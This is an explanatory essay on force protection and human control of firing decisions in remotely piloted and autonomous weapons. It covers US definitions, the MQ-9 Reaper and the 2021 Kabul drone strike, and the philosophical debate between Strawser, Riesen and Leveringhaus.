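# Force protection and human control of firing decisions in remotely piloted and autonomous weapons

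## What remotely piloted, semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons are

A remotely piloted weapon is an uncrewed armed machine, in the air or on the ground, that a person steers and fires over a data link. This radio, satellite or cable connection carries video to the operator and commands to the machine. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected, though it may track and reach them by itself. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. A supervised autonomous weapon is one that its operator can watch and stop from attacking.

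Armies want these weapons partly for force protection, which means keeping their own soldiers safe. The term does not cover civilians. A weapon can protect its user's soldiers and still kill bystanders, so a claim that robots "save lives" may refer to either group. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on military and intelligence uses of AI, lists protecting American troops and reducing harm to civilians as separate benefits.

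### The steps of an attack

An attack has six steps: find a possible target, identify it, track it, decide to attack it, fire, and assess the result. Military writers often call this sequence the "kill chain". Suppose an enemy armoured vehicle is at the edge of a wood and a unit wants to hit it with an FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small, cheap attack drone whose pilot sees through its camera.

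When a drone is remotely piloted, people do all the work that requires judgment. For example, a surveillance drone's camera might show a shape under the trees. Someone studies the video and concludes that it is an enemy vehicle, not a tractor or a friendly vehicle. The crew keeps it in view while a commander decides whether to strike. The pilot then fires the weapon by flying the attack drone into the vehicle, and the crew uses the surveillance camera to check the damage. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, counts three to six people for one such hit in Ukraine. Besides the pilot, they include the commander, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, and an engineer who prepares the explosive.

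A semi-autonomous drone does part of the pilot's work. The pilot marks the vehicle on the screen, and software tracks it and steers the drone through the last stretch of the flight. This is called terminal guidance, and it can work even after jamming (radio noise or false signals that break a data link or satellite navigation) has cut off the pilot's video. Software may also have flagged the shape under the trees earlier. A person still makes the firing decision, which is the decision to use a weapon against a particular target at a particular time.

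With an autonomous drone, people choose an area, a period and the kinds of target to attack, and then launch it. The drone's software searches the camera image for a match and attacks what it finds. It can hit a vehicle that nobody on the user's side knew existed. People still decide to attack, but earlier and in more general terms, for example by choosing to attack any vehicle of a certain kind that appears in the area that afternoon.

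| Step | Remotely piloted | Semi-autonomous | Supervised autonomous | Autonomous, no supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Person, from video | Person or machine | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Person | Person or machine | Machine | Machine |
| Track | Person | Usually machine | Machine | Machine |
| Decide | Person | Person | Machine, unless a person stops it | Machine |
| Fire | Person | Person or machine, after a person's decision | Machine | Machine |
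| Assess | Person | Person or machine | Person or machine | Machine, or a person later |

Real weapons fit these columns only loosely. In 2016 the US Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* proposed describing them by two quantities. Target specificity is how narrowly people have fixed the place, time and description of the target. Execution flexibility is how much the machine may do on its own to reach it. The paper's examples show why one scale is not enough. A robot that hunts a named person through a district has a very specific target and high execution flexibility, while a landmine has almost no flexibility and will kill whoever steps on it.

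### The American definitions

Most writers use the definitions in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) calls this the most commonly cited definition. The first version of the directive, from 2012, said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

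The Department of Defense defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets it attacks. Homing missiles that find their target only after launch also count as semi-autonomous if their crews use tactics that make it likely that the seeker will have only the chosen targets in view when it switches on.

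Much depends on the phrase "specific target group", for which the directive's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) treats it as only implied that a broad category such as "any armored vehicle" would be too wide. But the glossary explicitly says that "a general class of targets or a specific type of target" does not qualify, even if the type is one particular model of tank. The same article describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected or are selecting targets themselves.

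The directive has no separate class for remotely piloted weapons. It defines a remotely operated platform as one under the active control of an operator who is not physically on it, and it applies to any autonomous functions the platform has. It excludes munitions that the operator guides by hand. On a plain reading, this exclusion would cover an FPV drone whose pilot steers it all the way to impact.

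These are the 2023 definitions, and they may have changed. On June 5, 2026, the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that.

### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's place in the machine's cycle of sensing and acting. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) defines three. A person is "in the loop" when the machine does a task for a while, then stops and waits for human input before continuing. A person is "on the loop" when the machine continues by itself but the person monitors it and can intervene. A person is "out of the loop" when the machine does the task alone and nobody can intervene.

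The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches semi-autonomous weapons with a person "in the loop", supervised weapons with a person "on the loop", and fully autonomous weapons with a person "out of the loop". The primer contrasts supervised weapons with autonomous ones, whereas the directive's glossary counts supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon. Under the glossary's definition, a weapon can therefore be autonomous even when a person is watching it and can stop it.

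Neither vocabulary measures how complex the machine is. Scharre and Horowitz point out that people use "autonomy" for both a machine's complexity and its relationship to its operator, which vary independently. A mine, for example, is a simple mechanical switch that works with no human in the loop. The word also means little unless the task is specified. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is autonomous in its flying, but it is not an autonomous weapon if it waits for a person to pick each target.

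### One drone, several classes

The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can fall into different classes depending on how it is operated. Just Security reports that it can carry out a whole mission by itself, including recognising and tracking targets. Anduril has marketed it with an "operator on the loop", which would make it a supervised autonomous weapon, one that proceeds unless someone objects. Yet in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said that once the Altius has identified a potential target, the operator must decide whether to attack or abort. Operated that way, it is semi-autonomous. If a drone in supervised mode flies out of radio range and keeps attacking, nobody is supervising it. This account rests on what Anduril has told customers and journalists, and outsiders cannot easily check which mode a unit used on a given day.

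The directive adds to the difficulty because it defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what they are intended to do. A drone like the Altius could meet both definitions. To deal with this, the Department of Defense puts any weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode through the approval process for autonomous weapons. A description of a drone as "autonomous" is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the mode in which the crew flew it.

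It can also be unclear which components count as part of the weapon. CSIS argues that the definition should include the software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and chooses when to strike, because the choice is no longer made on the drone if it only flies where such software sends it. Scharre and Horowitz had already written in 2015 that a weapon system includes the sensor, the targeting process and the communications links along with the munition. Under this broader definition, determining who decided to fire requires examining more than the drone.

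### Removing the crew and removing the decision-maker

On April 2, 2026, the United States lost an F-15E fighter over Iran. According to CSIS, rescuing its crew of two took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. If the aircraft had been uncrewed, no rescuers would have been put at risk. The paper concludes that armies should move people away from the fighting in stages, first to remote-control stations and later "onto the loop rather than in it".

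Moving a pilot from a cockpit to a control station puts the pilot out of the enemy's reach, or at least further from it. Moving the same pilot from in the loop to on the loop changes who makes the firing decision, but not necessarily where the pilot is. Either change can happen without the other. A remotely piloted drone has nobody aboard, but a person decides every shot. A warship with its missile defences in automatic mode has a full crew aboard while a machine picks the targets. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had supervised defences of this general kind for bases and vehicles by 2015.

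Taking the person out of the firing decision can still protect soldiers, but less directly. Most uncrewed systems depend on a continuous link to an operator, and CSIS notes that without it they fall from the sky or drift off course. A drone that can finish its attack without the link may destroy a vehicle that would otherwise have shelled soldiers in a trench. One person supervising several drones may replace several crews that would otherwise have worked within range of enemy fire. These gains depend on local conditions, such as how heavy the jamming is and how close crews must be to the enemy. A crew already beyond the enemy's reach gains little protection from handing the firing decision to the weapon.

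### Formal and effective control

A person has formal control of a weapon if it cannot attack until that person presses a button. Effective control also requires enough time to think, enough information to judge the target, and the power to refuse. For example, two operators might both approve every strike. The first has watched a building for an hour on good video and can call off the attack without having to justify it. The second sees a blurred outline that the software has labelled "vehicle", has four seconds to respond, and knows that the commander expects a yes. Both weapons are semi-autonomous under the American definition, which depends on who selects the target, not on how well that person can judge it.

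In the directive, the Department of Defense wants operators to have controls that trained people can readily understand, clear feedback on the state of the system, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off, so that they can make informed decisions. These measures all concern the machine, so an operator could know exactly what the drone is doing but have very little idea who is in the truck it is targeting.

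The directive describes supervised weapons as designed so that an operator can end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Whether the operator can do so depends on how fast the weapon works and whether the communications link holds. If the link is jammed, no one can supervise the weapon, even if its maker sells it as supervised.

More human involvement at the last moment does not always mean more control. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a stretch of sea that patrols have just found empty of civilian ships may know more about what it will hit than an operator who has four seconds to judge a blurred image. American policy leaves room for this earlier control. According to the Congressional Research Service, the "human judgment" that the directive calls for means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why forces use a weapon, and does not require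 manual control of the weapon. Other governments and campaigners want "meaningful human control", a phrase they define in different ways. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the UN's expert group has since replaced that phrase with "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

### Three questions for any armed machine

A comparison of these weapons should include who on the user's side is still at risk. The term "uncrewed" describes only the machine, not the pilot, the engineer who arms it, whoever carries it forward or recovers it, or the infantry who may have to go in if it fails. Some of these people may be a continent away and others within mortar range.

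The next task is to establish who or what decides to fire, and on what information. The account should identify a person or a piece of software for each step of the attack, and include what the person could see, for how long, and whether a refusal would have stopped the weapon. The maker's label is not enough to establish this, since the same drone can run in several modes.

The last question is what a weapon's autonomy achieves that the next less autonomous weapon could not. Answering it requires comparing an autonomous drone with a semi-autonomous one, and a semi-autonomous drone with a remotely piloted one, against the same enemy and under the same jamming. Comparing an autonomous drone with an infantry assault overstates what autonomy adds to force protection, because a remotely piloted drone would have kept most of the same soldiers out of the assault. Where jamming is the problem, the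 fair comparison may be with a piloted drone controlled through a cable, because radio noise does not break a cable link.

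## The Reaper: a distant crew that fires every weapon

The MQ-9 Reaper is an American remotely piloted aircraft that carries cameras, radar and missiles and can watch one place for many hours. The US Air Force, Marine Corps and intelligence agencies fly it. Its crew may sit on another continent, but the aircraft fires only when a person gives the command.

### How a mission works

Two people fly a Reaper from a ground control station. The pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and the sensor operator runs the cameras. When they attack with a Hellfire, a laser-guided missile, the pilot fires it and the sensor operator keeps the laser on the target. Scharre (2015), in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, describes piloting a Reaper as ordinary stick-and-rudder flying by someone who is not on board. The Global Hawk, a larger surveillance drone, mostly flies itself while a person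 directs it with a keyboard and mouse.

The crew usually works in the United States, but the aircraft takes off from a base much nearer the fighting. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet, a team at that base handles take-off and landing, and the crew in the United States flies the rest of the mission over satellite links. *Drone, Inc*, a study by the corporate investigations group CorpWatch, reports that the local team uses a line-of-sight radio with a range of about 170 miles, passes control to the distant crew after take-off, and takes it back before landing.

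The local team is there because of the satellite delay. A geostationary satellite is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal takes about a quarter of a second to get there and back. A pilot who moves the stick waits at least half a second to see the result, plus any time added by relays and video processing. This matters little at high altitude, but it makes landing by hand dangerous. *SLR*, from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where many Reaper crews work, gives the delay as the reason for landing over local radio. The Air Force is now training crews to use automatic take-off and landing over the satellite link. *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, says this removes the need for a separate launch and landing crew.

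Analysts elsewhere also watch the video and help the pilot and sensor operator interpret it by comparing it with intercepted communications and informants' reports. A commander with what the military calls target engagement authority then decides whether to attack, and the pilot carries out the decision.

That commander may be much closer to the fighting than the pilot. After a Reaper strike in Kabul in August 2021, General Kenneth McKenzie told reporters that the authority lay with the commander of the strike cell, the team that ran drone attacks in the region (U.S. Central Command, 2021). *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* (Kaufman and Liebermann, CNN) places the cell in Qatar but reports that Major General Chris Donahue, who was at Kabul airport, authorised the attack. The accounts differ on who gave the order, but both attribute it to a commander rather than the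 pilot.

### Aircraft lost and people still exposed

In March and April 2025, Houthi forces in Yemen shot down seven Reapers in less than six weeks. Baldor (2025) reported in *Trump administration strikes on Houthi rebels have cost $200 million* that three of them fell in the final week, which suggested that Houthi aim was improving.

The United States lost far more Reapers in the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026. By August it had lost at least 45, about a quarter of the roughly 185 that the Air Force and Marine Corps had owned, according to officials quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026). Each costs $30 million to $50 million, depending on its sensors and weapons, so the total exceeds $1.3 billion. Iran had shot down 30 by July 8, according to a US official quoted in ABC News' *Iran has shot down 30 US Reaper drones,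 US official says* (2026), and another official said that some of the 45 crashed after their links failed.

None of these losses killed aircrew, because nobody was on board. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged by early October, including the 45 Reapers. The only deaths it mentions are of six people on a tanker aircraft that crashed in Iraq. It also reports that during the F-15E rescue in April, US forces deliberately destroyed two of their own transport aircraft that were supporting the search, and a rescue helicopter was damaged.

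Commanders can send an uncrewed aircraft on flights they would not order a crewed one to make, so an all-crewed force would probably have flown fewer such missions and lost fewer aircraft. The 45 Reaper losses therefore can't be counted as 45 crews saved. But the Reapers also benefited the crews of other aircraft. In March, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9s Over Iran* credited them with helping the United States avoid losing crewed fighters over hostile territory. This protection had limits, since the F-15E went down a few weeks later.

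The Reaper staff in most physical danger are the mechanics, weapons loaders, and launch and landing teams at bases in the region. Iranian attacks damaged five tankers on the ground at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia in March. In September they lightly damaged eight F-15s and severely damaged an A-10 attack aircraft at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan. The Congressional Research Service does not connect these attacks with Reaper units, but a mechanic at such a base is in the same danger whether working on Reapers or crewed aircraft. Automatic landing may keep some pilots out of the region, but people there will still have to fuel, arm and repair the aircraft.

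### Psychological harm to crews

Distance does not fully protect the crew in the United States, who may watch a person for hours, kill that person, and then study the result on screen. The medical review *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* describes drone operators with intrusive memories of strike footage, emotional numbness and guilt about civilian deaths. It reports that their rate of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is similar to that of some combat troops, and in some cases higher.

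The numbers behind this comparison are weak. The review cites a large study in which 8.2% of US Army drone operators developed PTSD within 24 months, but those operators were not Reaper crews, and the review reports that findings vary widely between studies. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 41 Israeli drone operators, 78% of whom had viewed battlefield scenes, and found average depression and anxiety scores well below the levels used for diagnosis. An average from such a small group can hide a few people with severe symptoms, and some operators may have been less candid because the researchers worked for the Israeli military. Remote crews clearly can suffer psychological harm, but the evidence does not establish how often Reaper crews do.

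### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

On August 26, 2021, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans during the American evacuation from Kabul airport. Three days later a Reaper fired a Hellfire at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an electrical engineer who worked for an American aid organisation.

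Commanders expected another attack at any moment. McKenzie said that in the 36 hours before the strike they received more than 60 reports of imminent threats, some contradictory, and that a white Corolla came up repeatedly. As many as six Reapers watched a compound that, according to the intelligence, ISIS-K planners were using. At 8:52 a.m. Ahmadi's Corolla stopped there, and drones followed it for the next eight hours.

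*Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) gives the fullest account of what the analysts thought. It draws on 66 pages of Central Command's investigation that the New York Times obtained through a lawsuit. Together with McKenzie's briefing, CNN's reporting and Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, it lets us compare what the video showed with what was actually happening.

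| On the video | What the military inferred | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops at a compound and its occupants collect a bag | Contact with ISIS-K; the airport bomber had carried a computer bag | Ahmadi was picking up a laptop from his boss's home |
| Men carefully load containers into the car | They are handling explosives | Ahmadi was taking water home to his family |
| The car makes many stops on an "erratic route" | The driver is evading surveillance | He was driving colleagues and running errands |
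| A man approaches the car in the last courtyard | He is part of the plot | He was Ahmadi's cousin, a former contractor for the US military |
| A large fireball follows the missile's impact | The car was full of explosives | A propane tank had probably ignited |

The car backed into the last courtyard at 4:51 p.m. One person told investigators that, by then, new intelligence suggested the airport attack would not come until the next day. The strike team worried it would lose the car if it waited. The car was also standing still, and the team thought the courtyard walls would shield people in the street from the blast. The missile, which the team had set to explode inside the car, hit at 4:53.

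The team believed there were no civilians in the courtyard. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, later found that the video showed a child about two minutes before launch, roughly when the car arrived. He told Stars and Stripes (2021) and other outlets that the child was "100% not obvious" and that the strike team had missed it. According to Just Security, he also told the New York Times that two children were visible nine seconds before launch. Airwars (2023), a group that tracks civilian deaths, quotes Central Command's investigation, which attributed the limited view to trees and a courtyard overhang. CIA analysts were also watching the car by drone and saw children moments before impact, but they were not sitting with the strike cell, and their information did not reach it in time.

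The assessment after the strike was quicker and more accurate than the one before it. A witness quoted in the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* learned of possible civilian casualties about 20 minutes after the missile hit. Within three hours, analysts had reviewed the video frame by frame and concluded that the strike had killed at least three children. But Central Command said publicly that day that it had "no indications" of civilian casualties. It did not admit that the strike had been a mistake until September 17, a week after a New York Times investigation.

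### What the review found

Said reviewed the strike for the secretary of defense and took sworn testimony from 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. According to the public summary of the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) ("CIVCAS" means civilian casualties), he found no violation of law. He blamed "execution errors," poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. He judged that the people involved had reached a conclusion that was wrong but not unreasonable given what they knew. He recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, wider sharing of information during an operation, and a review of how teams check for civilians before a strike.

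Just Security thought this was too generous. It pointed out that the Corolla is the most common car in Afghanistan, so the match proved very little. The strike cell also seemed not to know that one of Ahmadi's stops was the office of an American aid group, even though US forces had been in Kabul for 20 years. Said had recommended "red-teaming", in which someone is assigned to argue against the prevailing view, and Just Security asked why the military was not already doing this. The rules for the strike reportedly required only "reasonable certainty" about the target and the absence of civilians, whereas many other strikes required "near certainty".

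### Whether the decision was an informed one

By the usual tests, people had control of this weapon. They watched the car for hours with several aircraft, and commanders could have called off the strike. But they misidentified the driver, and more video did not correct the mistake. Once analysts suspected the car, they took each new stop and bag as further evidence against it. They observed the courtyard much less thoroughly, because the missile hit only two minutes after the car arrived.

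Said's finding that the team acted reasonably may excuse the people involved, but it is also a reason to doubt human control as a safeguard. If one reckless officer had caused the strike, the military could have removed that officer. If competent people following normal procedures can watch an aid worker for eight hours and decide he is a bomber, requiring a person to approve every strike will not prevent the same mistake.

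Force protection also influenced the decision. The military acted on a lower standard of certainty and was reluctant to wait because the soldiers at the airport were in danger, though the Reaper's crew was not. McKenzie also said no American forces or local partners were on the ground to help with the strike, because US troops had stayed inside the airfield. Staying there made the troops safer, but it meant nobody could inspect the car or ask about its driver.

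McKenzie argued that Kabul was a poor guide to planned strikes, in which analysts have time to learn a person's daily routine. The objection is fair, but longer observation does not always help. Airwars describes a 2016 attack in Raqqa, Syria, in which coalition forces watched a building for six hours, mistakenly concluded that the people there had weapons, and killed at least seven civilians. In Ramadi, Iraq, in 2015, a crew mistook a child for a heavy object that someone was dragging. Reviewers saw the mistake when they played the video on a 62-inch television. These cases show that Kabul was not a unique failure, but Airwars chose them because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often remote crews misjudge a target.

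The missile hit the car it was aimed at, so a more autonomous weapon would not have corrected the error. An autonomous drone programmed to attack a white Corolla that had stopped at the suspected compound would have attacked the same car. Image-recognition software might have detected the child in the courtyard, but the military could give that software to a remotely piloted aircraft's crew as a warning system and leave the firing decision with people. The Intercept (2021) called the evidence behind such strikes "often razor thin", and autonomy on the aircraft does not improve that evidence.

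### What autonomy would and would not fix

The case for more autonomous aircraft rests partly on the Reaper's practical weaknesses. Jamming or a technical fault can cut its link to the crew, each aircraft needs a large staff, and modern air defences can shoot it down.

A Reaper that loses its link can fly itself to a preprogrammed area until the crew regains control (Bentley, 2022, *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*). The crashes in the Iran war suggest that this does not always save the aircraft. A Reaper that could return to base and land without a link would be more likely to survive, and it would not have to choose targets. The automatic landing system that the Air Force is introducing cannot do this because it depends on the satellite connection.

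A better link would also help. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, has tested a link through satellites in low orbit, much closer to the ground. The company reports in *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World* that these satellites greatly reduce the delay and can support every phase of flight. These are a manufacturer's claims about early tests, and an enemy could try to jam the new link too.

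Attacking without a link requires more than flying without one. A crew could select a fixed target, such as a radar station, and let the aircraft finish the attack if the link failed, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous. The aircraft would have to make the firing decision itself only if the crew had not selected a target before losing contact. Letting it do so could be a military advantage against mobile missile launchers under heavy jamming. It would be dangerous on a mission like the one in Kabul, where the aircraft would have to judge who was in a car without help from analysts or commanders.

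Scharre wrote in 2015 that one person could already control several aircraft, and that the main obstacle was a cultural assumption that each aircraft needs its own pilot. The aircraft would have to do most of their own flying, as the Global Hawk does, but a person could still approve each shot, though experiments are needed to show how well people do this with many drones at once. Analysts are harder to replace, because the difficult part of the work in Kabul was interpreting the video. Software could search the footage for vehicles and people and leave the conclusions to humans. Most of the jobs this would save are far from the enemy, so it would mainly save money and personnel. The launch and landing teams are the exception, and automatic landing can bring them home without giving the aircraft any control over targeting.

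Autonomy helps least against air defences. The Reaper is slow and often flies low, which made it a fairly easy target for Iran and its allies. Flying high is not enough to protect it either. Baldor reported that Reapers generally fly above 40,000 feet, and the Houthis still shot down seven. A missile that can reach a Reaper can destroy it whether a person or a computer chooses the Reaper's targets. Software could react to an incoming missile without the satellite delay, but the aircraft would still be slow. A stealthier aircraft would be harder to find, and a distant crew could still fly it. It might need to stop transmitting for part of the flight to stay hidden, which is a reason to automate its navigation, but not necessarily its firing decisions.

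The Pentagon plans to replace the Reaper with cheaper armed surveillance drones that can attack in swarms. These may be no better at surviving, but the United States could afford to lose more of them. If each one still needed a pilot and a sensor operator, a swarm of 20 would require 40 people. Cheaper aircraft would therefore make automated flying more valuable, even if people still made every firing decision.

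## The argument that armies owe soldiers safer weapons

A Reaper pilot in Nevada can attack people in Asia who cannot shoot back. In "Moral Predators" (2010), the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that armies have a duty to protect their soldiers in this way whenever they can do so without losing something more important. He was defending remotely piloted aircraft, and he opposed weapons that operate without human supervision. Other writers think his reasoning supports those weapons too.

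### Strawser's argument

Strawser starts from his principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn (2022) quotes in full in *Killing from a Safe Distance*. Under this principle, someone who orders another person to pursue a good goal must, other things being equal, choose a means that does not violate justice, make the world worse, or expose that person to lethal risk. The risk is acceptable only if it helps to achieve the goal in a way that no safer method could. Jenkins (2014), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, gives the example of a police department that owns a bomb-disposal robot but sends an officer to defuse the bomb by hand.

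Jenkins breaks the argument into four steps:

1. When a goal is morally justified, an army must keep the risk to its soldiers as low as it can without giving up something more valuable.
2. Sending a drone usually puts soldiers at less risk than sending conventional forces.
3. Sending a drone usually gives up nothing more valuable.
4. Therefore, an army is sometimes obliged to send a drone.

The duty covers only just military actions, so an aggressor cannot appeal to it. It also does not apply if a drone would do the job much worse than a crewed aircraft.

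Few people dispute that armies should avoid pointless risks to their soldiers. Some critics doubt that drones reduce those risks overall, because remote crews suffer psychologically. Jenkins replies that this harm is surely smaller than the harm people could suffer on crewed missions. Most of the dispute is about whether using drones sacrifices something more valuable, such as the safety of civilians.

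Olsthoorn cites the 1999 Kosovo war, in which about 500 civilians died and NATO lost nobody. NATO's bombing would have been more precise if its pilots had flown lower, but they would have been in more danger. The philosopher Michael Walzer holds that soldiers must accept some extra risk to spare civilians, and a remote crew accepts none. But Olsthoorn points out that a drone can fly lower and slower than a crewed aircraft and send back detailed images, so it may protect both groups. Insisting on a crewed aircraft could then endanger civilians merely to prove the pilots' courage. This reply works only if the alternative is a crewed attack. Governments also use drones where they would not have sent a crewed aircraft, and civilians there would have been safer with no attack.

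Other critics object to killing without risk itself. The legal scholar Paul Kahn argues that soldiers may kill each other only because each endangers the other. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* applies this argument to AI-driven weapons. Strawser answers that a soldier fighting for a just cause does not owe an unjust enemy a fair chance. According to a blogger's *Review of Strawser's "Moral Predators"* (2024), he answered "So be it" to the complaint that local people see drones as cowardly, but conceded that armies should not use drones if studies showed that they reduced local support. If Kahn is right, his argument counts against a drone crew in Nevada about as much as against an autonomous weapon, so it gives little reason to prefer one to the other.

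### From remote control to autonomy

The same blogger reports that Strawser defended only weapons with a person in or on the loop and recommended that Western countries ban the development of weapons with nobody in the loop. Strawser saw that someone might use his principle to defend such weapons, but thought the objections to them were strong enough to override it. In 2015, he, Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins argued that killing in war requires moral judgment, which no list of rules can capture, and that software only follows rules.

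Riesen (2022), in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that anyone who accepts Strawser's case for drones should also accept autonomous weapons. He recognises that drone operators in a Nevada bunker are already about as safe as soldiers can be, so he extends the principle beyond lethal risk to psychological harm and "moral risk", the chance of becoming blameworthy for a wrongful killing. He argues that if an autonomous weapon obeyed the laws of war as well as the average human-controlled one, an army should use it, because fewer soldiers would have to decide to kill. Riesen answers the objection about moral judgment by saying that people would make the judgments in advance, for example about how much harm to civilians is acceptable. He thinks testing, not philosophy, should settle whether software can apply those judgments reliably.

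Riesen supports his point about guilt with a thought experiment in which the US military is considering a drone strike that would kill three terrorists and three civilians. He would rather have a panel of eleven people vote on the strike than leave it to one commander, even if both were equally likely to choose correctly, because each panel member would carry less of the blame for a mistake. In his view, spreading the blame is better, just as it is better for 100 people to feel a little pain than for one person to feel 100 times as much. He thinks autonomous weapons would similarly spread blame among designers, testers, regulators and operators.

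But the panel in this example is made up of people deciding on a strike by an ordinary drone. If sharing a decision protects soldiers from guilt, an army can divide it among people without handing it to a machine. Riesen's claim that no other feasible method would reduce these risks as much is therefore doubtful. The evidence on psychological harm to remote crews is also too weak to show how much suffering autonomous weapons would prevent.

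### How much protection autonomy adds

For lethal risk, which was Strawser's concern, we can state the comparison as a subtraction:

*added protection = risk to operators under remote control − risk to operators under autonomy*

"Operators" here includes everyone who prepares, launches and controls the weapon. Both risks must refer to the same mission under the same conditions. Because a risk cannot be less than zero, autonomy can at most remove the risk that remains under remote control. The table uses invented figures to show the arithmetic.

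| Situation | Deaths per 1,000 missions, remote control | Deaths per 1,000 missions, autonomy | Added protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator on another continent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Operator a few kilometres from the front, who leaves after launch | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Operator a few kilometres from the front, who stays to launch more drones | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Launch team goes forward, pilot works far to the rear | 4 | 4 | 0 |

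An operator on another continent faces almost no lethal risk that autonomy could remove. Autonomy would not reduce the danger to the mechanics and weapons loaders nearer the fighting, because they would have to service an autonomous aircraft too.

An operator a few kilometres from the front, where many Ukrainian drone crews work, has much more to gain. The crew is in danger while travelling to its position, launching the drone and flying it, and its radio signals may reveal its location. If the drone needs no commands after launch, the crew can leave immediately, which prevents three deaths per 1,000 missions in the table. The gain disappears if the commander keeps the crew in place to launch more drones.

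A crew might get some of the same protection more simply by placing its antenna well away from its shelter, so that an enemy who traces the signal hits the antenna. If this lowers expected deaths under remote control from five to three, autonomy can prevent only one more.

A launch team that must go forward either way is no safer if a computer, rather than a person, chooses the target. A short-range drone may have to take off close to the enemy even if its pilot is far to the rear and controls it through a relay, and the team has to carry it forward, arm it and launch it. An autonomous weapon can even put its own side in more danger, because it might mistake a friendly vehicle for an enemy one or come back with a live warhead that someone has to make safe.

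Comparing the risk to the crews of remotely piloted and autonomous weapons leaves out soldiers who operate neither. Suppose an enemy gun is shelling a platoon, and jamming stops eight out of ten remotely piloted drones from reaching it but only four out of ten autonomous ones. The autonomous drones would protect the platoon better because they are more likely to destroy the gun, even if their own crew is no safer. But to show that this protection requires an autonomous weapon, one would also have to test a drone controlled by cable, or one that keeps tracking the gun after a person has selected it. If either also gets through six times out of ten, letting the drone choose its own target adds no protection in this case.

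### Someone who can refuse

Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), which calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, briefly answers the claim that they would save soldiers. It argues that semi-autonomous weapons, which it says include armed drones, already do this because their operators can stay somewhere safe and still decide when to fire.

The reply is convincing for a crew in Nevada, but less so for a crew within range of enemy artillery. It also depends on a working data link. The best answer Human Rights Watch could give is that semi-autonomous weapons can use much the same tracking technology as autonomous ones, so losing the link would matter only if it happened before anyone had selected a target.

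In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) explains what an army might lose by leaving the decision to fire to a machine. People can decline to kill even when they have orders and the law permits it. Robert Graves, a British officer in the First World War, chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was bathing. The soldier had no right to be spared, but Leveringhaus would say Graves was free to act from pity or mercy. An autonomous weapon carries out its instructions once it has picked a target, so nobody can reconsider at that moment. Leveringhaus calls this the Argument from Human Agency.

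Leveringhaus accepts much of the objection that modern weapons have already removed most chances for mercy, since pilots who bomb from high altitude seldom see the people they kill. But he points out that the bomber pilot still has to decide whether to press the button. A drone operator has the same choice and may have watched the target for much longer. The supervisor of an autonomous weapon can also intervene, though Leveringhaus admits that the chance to do so may be "vanishingly small". To the extent that it is, his argument also counts against supervised weapons.

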